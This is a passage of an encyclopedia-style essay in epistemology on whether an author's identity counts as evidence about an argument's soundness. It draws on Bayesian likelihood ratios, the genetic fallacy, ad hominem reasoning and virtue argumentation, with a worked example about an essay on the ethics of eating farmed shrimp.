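# Whether a speaker's identity is legitimate evidence about an argument's soundness

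## What it means to ask whether the speaker matters

Whether a speaker's identity is legitimate evidence about an argument's soundness is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. An argument is sound if its reasoning holds and its premises are true, and neither depends on who states it, so a correct proof is still correct when a known liar recites it. But readers have to judge soundness with limited time and knowledge, and most people in that position pay attention to who is speaking. Teachers of logic warn against the genetic fallacy, roughly the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. Philosophers who study how people learn from one another reply that most of what anyone knows rests on someone else's word, so that person's reliability is relevant. The same question now arises for arguments that AI systems write.

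### Arguments, validity and soundness

An argument consists of premises, which are statements offered as evidence, and a conclusion they are meant to support. Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* distinguishes two kinds. Someone making a deductive argument claims that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, while someone making an inductive argument claims only that they would give some grounds for it. Soundness, in the sense used here, applies to deductive arguments. A reader can usually put a moral essay into deductive form by writing out its unstated assumptions.

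A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were. An argument can also be invalid even if every statement in it is true. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is roughly that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so he is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the same form could also lead from true premises to the false conclusion that a gardener living at the Vatican is a pope.

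A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. The notes for a logic course, *Philosophy 112*, describe this as good reasoning from good information. Checking for soundness therefore means testing both the argument's form and its premises. Anyone with some patience can test the form at a desk, but testing the premises may take a laboratory or years of training.

Since readers differ in those resources, the same argument can seem sounder to one reader than to another, even though its soundness is the same for everybody. Apparent soundness is how sound an argument seems to a given reader who has examined it. A skilled writer can raise it without making any premise truer.

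### Three questions that people run together

"Is this a good argument?" can stand for at least three questions: what makes the argument sound, what is evidence that it is sound, and whether its conclusion is true. Disputes about whether the speaker matters often depend on someone switching from one of these questions to another.

An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The author's honesty, motives and training do not affect its soundness. This holds even for arguments that contain the word "I". "I am a biologist" is true when some people say it and false when others do, but replacing the pronoun with the speaker's name removes that dependence.

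Evidence that an argument is sound includes much more than what makes it sound, because something can be evidence of a fact without being part of that fact. A ringing smoke alarm, for example, is evidence of a fire but not part of the fire. Likewise, a hostile expert's failure to find a mistake does not make an argument sound, but it could reasonably raise a reader's opinion of the argument. Nobody disputes that authorship does not make an argument sound, but this leaves open whether authorship is evidence that the argument is sound.

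A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound argument may have one too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a flaw in one argument for a claim is not a reason to reject the claim. For example, someone might argue that Paris is the capital of France because all large cities are capitals. The argument is unsound, but its conclusion is true. A reader who learns that an author can't be trusted may have lost a reason to believe the conclusion, but this doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

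### Credence and the likelihood ratio

Evidence and belief both vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and should change according to a set rule as evidence comes in. On their account, evidence for a claim is whatever ought to raise one's credence in it.

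The rule for the change is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

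Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, work through an example of a screening test for a disease that affects 0.5% of people. The prior odds of having the disease are therefore about 1 to 199. The test comes out positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 divided by 0.02, or about 50. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, or roughly a 20% chance of having the disease. The positive result is strong evidence of disease because it multiplies the odds by about 50, but the person is still probably healthy. How much evidence changes a belief doesn't by itself determine how probable the belief ends up, and this also applies to anything a reader learns about an author.

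When a second piece of evidence arrives, we have to calculate its likelihood ratio given the first. Orloff and Bloom allow the separate ratios to be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose the laboratory repeats the test on the same blood sample, and whatever caused a false positive the first time is bound to cause it again. After one positive, a second is certain whether or not the person is ill, so its ratio is 1, although on its own it would have been as informative as the first. A reader who studies an argument and then learns who wrote it also receives a second piece of evidence, and its weight depends on what the text has already revealed.

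### Testimony

In philosophy, testimony is an assertion that a speaker offers for others to believe on the speaker's word. It includes courtroom evidence, but also a friend's report of last night's score or a sentence in a textbook. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018).

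With testimony, the speaker makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two cases in which a hiker learns that a plant is Pacific poison oak, once from a local who knows a little about plants and once from a plant biologist who studies that species. The hiker's belief seems better supported in the biologist's case, even though the claim and the plant are the same. The entry also notes that philosophers disagree about the limits of testimony. Nobody doubts that a friend's say-so can justify the belief that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear whether say-so alone can justify the belief that eating the truck's beef is morally wrong.

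Philosophers also disagree about what counts as testifying. C. A. J. Coady required that the speaker have the relevant competence or credentials. Elizabeth Fricker dropped this requirement, which seems right, since an incompetent witness still testifies. Jennifer Lackey distinguished what a speaker reasonably intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes a communication to convey. Her distinction is useful when the author is an AI system, because a reader can take information from its text without deciding whether the system intends anything.

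An argument seems to differ from testimony in that its author gives reasons for the reader to check. But most arguments also contain testimony, because a premise that a reader cannot check is testimony for that reader, whatever the author intended.

### An essay about farmed shrimp

Suppose a reader comes across an essay whose author argues that eating farmed shrimp is wrong. The author states three premises:

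1. Farmed shrimp can suffer.
2. Farming makes them suffer greatly.
3. Causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong.

The reader can check the logic, and a careful one will notice that the premises are about farming and causing suffering, while the conclusion is about eating. To close this gap, the essay needs the unstated premise that people who eat farmed shrimp help to cause the suffering and do so for a small pleasure. Some logicians fill gaps by reading an implicit premise into the argument, a move the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for simpler cases. With that premise added, the argument's form is valid, and the reader can see this without the author's help. The reader can also test the moral principle by reflection, applying it to other cases, such as a person who torments dogs for amusement, and asking whether it gives the right answers.

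An animal may pull away from an injury by reflex, without feeling anything. In *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025), Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, explains how experimenters try to rule this out. One method is to give a crustacean electric shocks inside a dark shelter, which it badly needs, and see whether it leaves and keeps avoiding the shelter long after the shocks have stopped. A lay reader can follow this reasoning but cannot run the experiment or tell whether results from other crustaceans apply to the farmed species.

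Specialists are unsure about that as well. The review *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022) assessed decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimp, against criteria for sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. It found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs and weaker evidence, so far, in penaeid shrimps, the group that includes the main farmed species. Browning, Burn and colleagues (2025), in *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, write that for penaeid shrimp there is "little evidence one way or the other". Campbell and Lee (2025), in *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)*, attribute this to a shortage of research on the smaller species. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that shrimp feel nothing.

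The claim that farmed shrimp suffer greatly raises further questions of fact. Browning and colleagues describe eyestalk ablation, in which farms remove one or both eyestalks from breeding females to make them produce eggs. The animals recoil or rub the wound, and a local anaesthetic reduces these reactions. But ablation affects only breeding stock, a small part of the roughly 440 billion shrimp farmed each year, according to an estimate Campbell and Lee cite. Slaughter affects nearly all of those that survive to harvest. Many farms kill shrimp by asphyxiation, which Browning and colleagues think is highly unlikely to be humane, although no one has studied it. Welfare assessment for shrimp is still limited and under development, according to idw's *Animal welfare in shrimp aquaculture* (2026), a press release on a new manual for farmers.

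The credences in this example are invented. Before learning who wrote the essay, the reader gives 0.5 to the claim that farmed shrimp can suffer, 0.8 to the claim that farming makes them suffer greatly if they can, and 0.9 to the moral principle. The reader also grants the unstated premise and treats the principle as independent of the biology, so the credence that the argument is sound is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36.

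The credence that eating farmed shrimp is wrong may be higher. If shrimp feel nothing, the essay is unsound, but eating them might be wrong for other reasons, such as damage to coastal habitats. It might also be wrong to risk causing suffering when nobody knows whether shrimp feel it. Such precaution has already shaped policy. In their 2021 report to the UK government, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues recommended that animal welfare law regard all decapods as sentient, despite the thin evidence on farmed shrimp. If the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the conclusion is true if the argument is unsound, the credence in the conclusion is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25, or 0.52.

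Suppose the essay's author is a marine biologist, a campaign group or an AI system. Real authors of different kinds tend to word such premises differently. PETA UK's campaign page *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* states flatly that decapods can suffer and cites "overwhelming scientific evidence". Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, writes that we cannot know whether crustaceans feel pain, though experiments suggest they might. In the example, the wording is identical whoever the author is, so only the author's identity could make a difference.

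### The question

The reader has read the essay, repaired and checked its logic, thought about the principle, and arrived at a credence of 0.36 that the argument is sound. Then the reader learns who wrote it. By Bayes' theorem, what matters is the likelihood ratio of that news, given everything the reader has already taken from the text:

P(this author | sound, this text) ÷ P(this author | unsound, this text)

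The question is whether, among essays that read exactly like this one, a marine biologist, a campaign group or an AI system is more often the author when the argument is sound than when it is unsound. If the two frequencies are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reader's credence should stay at 0.36, as it would without the name. If they differ, authorship is evidence about soundness, and a reader who ignores it needs a reason to.

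## The genetic fallacy and the view that arguments stand on content alone

Many logic textbooks list the genetic fallacy among the common errors of reasoning. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, thinks the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s and cites the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel for its original meaning. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry, in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), credits the pair with coining the term. Their 1934 book, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*, was probably the most influential American textbook on the subject of its half-century, according to the biographical article *Nagel, Ernest*.

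The genetic fallacy originally meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history. Hans Reichenbach made a similar distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), where he separated the context of discovery from the context of justification (Ward 2010, *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*). How a physicist comes upon a theorem belongs to the context of discovery, which is a matter for psychologists and historians. The context of justification covers how the physicist then presents the theorem so that others can see what supports it.

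Ward also cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that this mattered to Reichenbach in the 1930s because, if a scientist's personal characteristics have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is valid, nobody can separate "Jewish and Aryan science". The view that arguments stand on content alone therefore protected people from having their work dismissed because of who they were. Anyone who wants to treat a speaker's identity as evidence again should be able to explain how people would keep that protection.

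A bad origin can also distract from a good case. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, according to Boudry, and the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up when Western countries later considered their own bans. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

Later authors broadened the term in different ways. Some textbooks count any evaluation of a claim by its origin as the fallacy, while others count only attempts to discredit one. Klement points out that Morris Engel's textbook defines the fallacy as condemning a claim's source, but explains it by saying that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability. That explanation would rule out praising the source as well. Klement gives the example of a politician's position on gun control. Adopting it only because a study shows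 that voters demand it doesn't make it wrong, and adopting it at great cost to her campaign may be courageous but doesn't make it right.

Klement uses the neutral term "genetic reasoning" for any attempt to support or discredit a claim or argument by appealing to how it came about, so that the definition doesn't settle whether such reasoning is fallacious. Some of it is, and the task is to identify which instances are.

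### Attacks on the person

An ad hominem argument is a response to a claim based on something about the person who makes it. Some textbooks treat the genetic fallacy as a type of ad hominem, but the two only overlap. Genetic reasoning can be based on an origin that involves no speaker, such as a dream or a faulty instrument, while an ad hominem can be based on something that played no part in producing the claim, such as the speaker's failure to live by it.

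Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, describes the abusive ad hominem as an attack on someone's character meant to discredit what they say, such as "she's a liar". A circumstantial ad hominem points to the speaker's situation, usually to something the speaker stands to gain, as in "he would say that, he owns a shrimp farm". In a tu quoque, Latin for "you too", the respondent points out that the speaker's conduct or other statements contradict the claim. Bondy also lists arguing from premises the opponent already accepts, a form that goes back to John Locke and that hardly anyone objects to.

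The tu quoque is the most instructive of these because it often feels justified. A father who smokes tells his son not to, since smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and the son replies that the father smokes too. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, sums up the traditional view of such replies, which is that the son may fairly ask his father to be consistent but has not given a good argument. The traditional view is plainly right if the son concludes that smoking is harmless.

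Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, finds a better argument in the same reply. The father regularly does what he advises against, so perhaps he doesn't believe his own advice. Someone has to be sincere to be an authority, so the son has less reason to accept the advice on his father's word. The argument doesn't bear on the health effects of smoking.

Aikin adds conditions that conduct must meet to count as evidence of insincerity. It has to be habitual. A vegetarian who once gave in and ate ribs was weak-willed but may still have been sincere. The circumstances also have to be similar. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up later himself isn't applying a double standard, because small children need more sleep. Finally, the words and the conduct have to be close in time. An atheist's childhood service as an altar boy is no evidence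 of what the atheist believes now.

Hypocrisy can also be evidence that people can't carry out a proposal. If someone with every means and motive to follow a plan regularly fails to, the plan may demand too much. Critics of Al Gore made this kind of point about the flights he took while campaigning on climate change. Aikin shows how a speaker can use such an attack to support his own case, which he calls "tu quoque judo". If even Gore can't avoid flying, this supports his complaint that governments and industry have done too little to provide alternatives. The smoking father can respond in the same way, since his inability to quit something he knows is bad for him is good evidence that smoking is addictive.

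One objection is that a speaker's identity is irrelevant once the speaker has given an argument. If the father cites medical findings, the son should look at the findings. Aikin replies that a speaker's insincerity or incompetence is "meta evidence" about the argument. An argument from such a speaker may look valid but rest on cherry-picked evidence, or ignore standard objections that a newcomer to the field has never heard of. This reply works for readers who don't know the field, but it is much weaker for those who do, because they can look for the missing objections themselves.

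### The content-only argument, premise by premise

Behind the textbook warnings lies an argument that looks very hard to resist. Written out in full, it runs:

1. An argument is sound if and only if it is valid and all its premises are true.
2. Whether it is valid does not vary with who states it.
3. Whether its premises are true does not vary with who states them.
4. So whether it is sound does not vary with who states it.
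5. So the speaker's identity is irrelevant to whether it is sound.

The first premise is a definition. Philosophers often support the second by imagining an evil speaker. Lawrence Hinman wrote that if Hitler used modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", the argument would be valid. Klement supports the third by observing that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether perception or a blow to the head caused it.

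The apparent exceptions to premises 2 and 3 all concern what the argument is. The philosopher Roy Sorensen imagines someone who says that it is hot here, then that it is humid here, and concludes that it is both hot and humid here. The argument is valid if the speaker stays in one place, but not if the speaker states the first premise in Cairo and the second in Bergen. As with the word "I", replacing "here" with the name of the place removes the problem. Klement mentions beliefs about beliefs as another exception. The belief that all beliefs come from perception can be refuted by its own history, if it came from somewhere else. That history is part of what the belief is about, so anyone judging the belief's content has to look at its history.

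Step 4 therefore stands, and a speaker's wisdom or wickedness cannot make an argument sound or unsound. The problem is the move from step 4 to step 5, because "irrelevant" has two meanings. It may mean that the speaker's identity plays no part in making the argument sound, which follows from step 4. It may also mean that the speaker's identity is no evidence of whether the argument is sound, which does not follow.

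Suppose Ada and Ben have each written 100 arguments, and 70 of Ada's are sound but only 30 of Ben's. If Ben read Ada's arguments aloud, 70 of them would still be sound, so steps 1 to 4 hold. Now suppose someone draws one of the 200 arguments at random and, before reading it, learns that Ada wrote it. Their credence that it is sound should rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Step 4 is about moving a single argument from one speaker to another, but the evidence depends on which arguments come from which speakers.

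Some definitions of the genetic fallacy hide this gap. In a passage that Ward quotes, Abraham Kaplan defined it as judging an assertion's truth by its source "rather than by the evidence or argument available for it". This definition assumes that the source is not part of the evidence, which is what step 5 was supposed to establish.

The Ada and Ben example concerns someone who has not read the argument. A careful reader may already have learned from the text whatever the speaker's name could add, and then the name would not change their assessment. Whether this is so depends on the reader and the text, so a definition of soundness cannot settle it.

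### Reliable, unreliable and anti-reliable origins

If origins can be evidence, some patterns of genetic reasoning should work. In the simplest of several that Klement sets out, the causes of someone's belief include the fact that would make it true. If the cat's being on the mat caused my belief that it is there, then the belief is true. The inference is valid but nearly useless, because we must already know where the cat is to know that it caused the belief.

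A more useful pattern relies on a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Klement's example is a person with normal eyesight looking at a medium-sized object from three to ten feet away in broad daylight. Beliefs formed this way are almost always true, so this one probably is too. This is a strong inductive inference. In a third pattern, the belief comes from another fact that makes it likely to be true. For instance, a night of heavy rain may lead someone to believe that the river has flooded.

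People rarely know for certain where a belief came from, so they often have to infer its origin. Klement, writing before the 2004 Olympics, imagines being convinced that they will take place in Athens without remembering how the belief arose. The best explanation is that it came from a newspaper or something similar, and newspapers are reliable on such matters, so the belief is probably true.

Moral philosophers sometimes reason in the same way, arguing that the best explanation of widespread agreement in moral intuitions is that people somehow detect moral truths. A critic may reply that the intuitions came from the believers' culture or evolutionary history. Klement defends this reply as legitimate, though it sounds like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the argument rests on a claim about where the intuitions came from and the critic disputes that claim. If the critic is right, the argument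 is unsound, although the intuitions may still be correct.

Klement extends this to whole arguments. Some ways of coming to advance or accept an argument may lead to sound arguments more often than unsound ones, and a person who knows that an argument was reached in such a way has a genetic reason to think it sound. Suppose a mathematician has just finished a long proof of a surprising theorem and doubts whether it is right. The mathematician may be reassured by a good record of judging proofs. This reassurance is genetic reasoning, although the proof is not. It would weaken if a colleague pointed out that the mathematician had checked the proof in a hurry, under pressure to publish.

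All of these patterns lead to a favourable verdict. Klement argues that unfavourable ones are much harder to reach, because an origin found to be bad is usually only unreliable. A person who gets beliefs from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is still right about half the time. Learning that a belief has an unreliable origin removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to think it false. Only an anti-reliable origin, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, gives a reason against the belief, and such origins are rare. Klement's example is teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

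Boudry, who thinks that the whole concept of the genetic fallacy is flawed, offers a case that seems to contradict this. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and we learn that he suffers from clinical delusions of persecution, we stop taking the suspicion seriously, so his illness seems to make the wiretap less likely. The two views are compatible, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Our credence in a wiretap was 0.001 before the friend spoke, and it rose to 0.2 when he did, because we thought he was sane. When we learn of the delusions, it falls back to 0.001. This is a large drop, as Boudry says, but it only returns our credence to its low starting point, so, as Klement says, the illness is no evidence against a wiretap.

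The same point exposes a weakness in Klement's definition. Klement counts trust in an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions as possibly anti-reliable, since most such predictions turn out false. But detailed predictions about someone's life are nearly always false whoever makes them. If the astrologer is guessing, the likelihood ratio of the astrologer's saying so is 1, and the prediction is no less probable than it was before. So even a source that is usually wrong counts against a claim only if it is more likely to make that claim when the claim is false than when it is true.

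This matters especially for arguments, because an argument with several doubtful premises is probably unsound no matter who wrote it. The reader of the shrimp essay gave it a credence of 0.36 before learning anything about its author. If most of the author's other essays turned out to be unsound, that could just mean the author writes about difficult subjects.

Klement's asymmetry also preserves the protection that mattered to Reichenbach. To dismiss a scientist's word because of the scientist's race, a critic would have to show that race affects how often such scientists are right. To treat that word as evidence against the hypothesis, the critic would have to show that such scientists are more likely to assert a hypothesis when it is false. The critic can't show either just by pointing to the scientist's race. Ward similarly notes that, on the traditional view, anyone who thinks a belief's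 causal history bears on its justification has to establish that connection separately.

### Whether the arguer's character bears on the argument

Over the past two decades, philosophers of argumentation have disputed whether an arguer's character is relevant to their argument. Virtue argumentation theorists, including Andrew Aberdein, explain what makes an argument good partly by the arguer's virtues, such as honesty and open-mindedness. Critics reply that this treats the ad hominem fallacy as a legitimate way to evaluate arguments.

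Bowell and Kingsbury (2013), in *Virtue and Argument*, are among those critics. They call an argument good if its premises provide sufficient justification for believing its conclusion. People who argue usually also assert their premises, and Bowell and Kingsbury concede that if a listener accepts a premise purely because the arguer has asserted it, the arguer's honesty and competence matter just as they would for any other testimony. But they hold that no fact about the arguer can change whether the premises, if true, would support the conclusion.

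They imagine a brewing company's chief executive arguing that the legal drinking age should not be raised. The executive has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but they hold that this alone is no reason to reject the argument. The distinction between premises and structure explains why the case still feels uncomfortable. One premise might be that raising the age in other countries did not reduce road deaths. A listener who looks up the figures can ignore who is speaking, but one who takes them on trust is relying on a person with a motive to misstate them. It is appropriate to suspect that premise, but the suspicion does not extend to the reasoning.

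Bowell and Kingsbury then test the line on a harder case. Someone argues that Tom is not fluent in German because he is a New Zealander and only 2% of New Zealanders are. On that information, the conclusion has a probability of 0.98. But Tom might be New Zealand's ambassador to Germany, in which case the premises would still be true but would no longer support the conclusion. A listener therefore has reason to ask whether the arguer is the sort of person who would mention this or the sort who enjoys playing tricks. The arguer's character seems to affect the link between premises and conclusion.

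Bowell and Kingsbury offer two ways to resist that reading. We can leave the argument unchanged and call it strong for anyone who knows only what the premises state. Or we can add an unstated premise, roughly that nothing unusual about Tom affects how likely he is to speak German. The arguer's character then bears on whether to believe the added premise, but still not on the argument's structure. They also note that the difficulty disappears if the argument is deductive. If no New Zealanders spoke German, Tom's job would make no difference.

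In the Monty Hall puzzle, the doubt is about the reasoning itself. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door from the other two and lets the contestant switch. The first pick is right one time in three, and opening a losing door doesn't change that, because the host can always find one to open. The other two times, the prize is behind the remaining door, so switching doubles the chance of winning. The reasoning is easy to get wrong. If the host had opened a door at random and happened to miss the prize, switching would make no difference.

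Bowell and Kingsbury describe a person who almost follows the explanation of an argument but no longer grasps it ten minutes later. Reliable experts assure her that the argument is watertight, and it is reasonable for her to believe them. According to Bowell and Kingsbury, she has accepted the conclusion without being able to evaluate the argument's structure, because she trusts the arguer not to put forward a structurally bad argument.

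That is a fair description, but in giving it Bowell and Kingsbury concede more than they seem to intend. Someone who trusts that the arguer would not offer a structurally bad argument believes, because of who the arguer is, that this argument is structurally good. The experts' identity is therefore her evidence about its structure. Bowell and Kingsbury are right that no fact about the arguer makes an argument valid, and that deferring is different from checking. But the arguer's identity can still be evidence of validity for someone who cannot check.

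### Replies from the virtue theorists

Aberdein's *In Defence of Virtue* (2014) answers with a distinction that fits Klement's asymmetry. A rebutting reply gives a reason to think a claim false, while an undercutting reply removes a reason for thinking it true. Aberdein reads Bowell and Kingsbury as allowing character to rebut but not to undercut, and cites several philosophers who hold the reverse. That reading seems unfair, because Bowell and Kingsbury's own examples are of undercutting. They write that if someone is habitually dishonest, we should not accept a claim solely because that person has made it.

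Bondy distinguishes undercutting replies that target a premise from those that target the link between premises and conclusion. Everyone in the dispute accepts the first kind, so the disagreement is only about the second, of which Aberdein gives several examples.

In 2013, someone tweeting under a version of a veteran Labour politician's name pointed out that 18 of Britain's 29 cabinet ministers were millionaires and predicted that each would get a £42,000 tax cut the next day. The argument looks valid if we add that all millionaires would get the cut. But "millionaire" normally means someone with at least £1 million in wealth, whereas the cut was for people with an income of at least £1 million a year. The Labour Party had been using the word in the second sense, so a reader who knew this and recognised the name could easily spot the switch.

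In this case, the speaker's identity helps the reader work out which argument is being made. Once both meanings are clear, the argument is invalid whoever posted it. Aberdein agrees that validity doesn't depend on the arguer when "argument" means an argument form. But a reader has to find that form in the sentences people utter, and knowing the author can help, although a reader who knew the tax rules would have caught this mistake without knowing who wrote it.

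Aberdein's objection to the treatment of the New Zealander is that an arguer has not asserted an unstated premise. Supplying it is part of appraising the argument, so the appraisal does take character into account. The disagreement is largely about how to classify the role of character, since both sides think a listener should trust the argument less if the arguer is a trickster. Bowell and Kingsbury's method is more convenient for someone asking about soundness, because it makes the argument deductive and shows exactly which premise the listener is taking on trust. The wider problem of what an arguer leaves out needs separate treatment.

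Aberdein concedes that the person puzzled by Monty Hall is relying mainly on authority, and turns to expert mathematicians instead. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos found that experts rated some mathematical arguments as more persuasive when the researchers attributed them to a respected mathematician. The researchers had asked how far the argument itself convinced the participants. This is good evidence that experts use the source when they judge an argument, but it doesn't show that they are right to, because the result could also reflect undue respect for a famous name.

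Aberdein also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published a list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. The signs include authors switching to weasel words by the end and failing to build on any earlier work. Aberdein rightly classes these as judgments of the authors' conduct, but a reader could make both from an anonymous manuscript. Aaronson also meant the list to help people decide whether a paper is worth reading, before they check the proof. The list supports using indirect evidence at that stage, but it has little bearing on whether an author's name is evidence.

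Aberdein thinks that only some of an arguer's faults bear on the argument. Bias, conflicts of interest and deception do, because they affect how people argue. A critic who cites another failing, such as drunkenness or vanity, would first have to show that it makes the person argue badly. This requirement is another safeguard of the kind Reichenbach wanted.

Bondy agrees with Bowell and Kingsbury about the link between premises and conclusion. An arguer does not normally ask an audience to accept the inference on the arguer's word. An audience that accepts it on that basis has stopped assessing the argument and is treating the conclusion as testimony. Gary Jason, whom Bondy quotes, makes the same point about people who lack the time to gather more evidence. This correctly describes what the audience is doing, but the audience may still end up with a well-founded belief that the inference is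 valid, for the same reason as the person puzzled by Monty Hall.

Bondy disagrees with Bowell and Kingsbury about whether a good argument stays good wherever someone uses it. They say that a person who recites a valid argument with true premises, without understanding it, has accidentally put forward a good argument. Bondy replies that, by their own definition, a good argument has to justify belief, and a sound argument gives no justification to people who can't see that it is sound. The quality of an argument varies with the evidence available to its audience, but its soundness does not. Much of the disagreement over whether "good arguments" depend on people comes from using that phrase both for arguments that are sound and for arguments that justify belief to an audience.

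McKeon (2024), in *On the Virtue-Theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal*, defends the virtue theorists with a similar observation. McKeon grants that an argument's cogency, meaning how well its premises support its conclusion, is independent of the arguer. But people use arguments for many purposes, and an argument in use can be good in one respect, such as cogency, without being good in another, such as the honesty, care or humility with which the arguer put it forward. Judging how the arguer put it forward doesn't compete with judging its cogency, so in McKeon's view Bowell and Kingsbury have not refuted the virtue theorists.

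This rescues the virtue theorists from contradiction, but it doesn't address whether an argument is sound. An honestly presented argument is good in one sense and may still have a false premise. McKeon's comparison with kitchen knives is more useful. An expert chooses a knife partly because it is good for a particular cut, and the choice doesn't make it good. So anyone who sees the expert choose it has learned something about the knife.

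McKeon then suggests that virtuous arguing is typically enough to make the use of an argument good all things considered, but admits that this needs empirical support. The philosopher José Gascón has doubted even the weaker idea that virtue is a useful sign of a good argument. As McKeon explains the worry, people of poor intellectual character produce good arguments all too often, and it may be harder to check whether someone is virtuous than whether the argument is cogent. The force of this practical objection depends on the reader. A logician can check a short proof faster than a biography, but a reader who can't assess the biology in the shrimp essay may find it much easier to look up the author's qualifications.

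*Virtues Suffice for Argument Evaluation* (Aberdein 2023) brings the two camps closer still. It replies to Harvey Siegel, who holds that the arguer's character is irrelevant to an argument's strength. Aberdein defines a good argument as one that a virtuous arguer, arguing virtuously, would use, so a scoundrel can give a good argument and a saint a bad one. Aberdein expects to evaluate individual arguments much as Siegel does, by how well their premises support their conclusions. They still disagree about why anyone ought to evaluate arguments that way, but they largely agree that the actual speaker's character does not make an argument sound.

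### What survives of the fallacy charge

Two mistakes can still be called genetic fallacies. The first is to let an argument's origin override content that one has already checked. Boudry's example is the theorem that there is no largest prime number. Someone who has the proof can ignore the fact that they learned it while drunk or from a mathematics teacher who was a Nazi. The same holds for any part of an argument that a reader has checked. The reader of the shrimp essay has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the stated premises and the one added to them, so learning that the author is a campaign group is no reason to call the inference invalid. It could still be relevant to the claim that shrimp can suffer, which the reader has not been able to check.

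The second mistake is to treat lost support as disproof. Suppose the reader would have given that claim a credence of 0.4 without the essay, and the essay's confident assertion raised it to 0.5. If the reader then learns that the author makes up biological claims without regard to whether they are true, the credence should return to 0.4. With the other figures unchanged, the credence that the argument is sound falls from 0.36 to about 0.29, and the credence that eating farmed shrimp is wrong from 0.52 to about 0.47. A reader who instead decides that shrimp can't suffer, because an unreliable author said they could, will lower these credences to 0 and 0.25 without having learned anything about shrimp that justifies the change.

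## How a Bayesian reader weighs content and source together

A reader who can't run experiments on shrimp still has to decide how much to believe someone who says that farmed shrimp can suffer. In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave a simple model of this decision, in which the reader is unsure about both the claim and the person making it. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applied the model to everyday arguments and tested it on people.

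The model has three variables: the claim (H), the source's reliability (Rel), and the source's report that H is true. The report depends on both H and Rel, which are independent of each other before the source speaks. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) explain in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* that, in Bovens and Hartmann's basic version, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one does no better than a coin flip. P(Rel) is the reader's credence that the source is reliable, meaning both competent and honest. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood may still recommend the wrong kind because there is a surplus of it to sell.

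To apply Bayes' theorem, the reader needs the probability of the report if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. The first of these is:

P(report | H) = P(report | H, Rel) × P(Rel) + P(report | H, ¬Rel) × P(¬Rel)

Replacing H with ¬H ("not H") throughout gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. Dividing the probability of the report if the claim is true by this probability gives an ordinary likelihood ratio, as Hahn and colleagues point out, so the model needs no special rule for arguments from authority.

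### The same claim from two sources

Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that farmed shrimp can suffer, before counting any testimony. Suppose also that a reliable source would affirm the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, which allows for honest mistakes. An unreliable source would affirm it with probability 0.5 either way.

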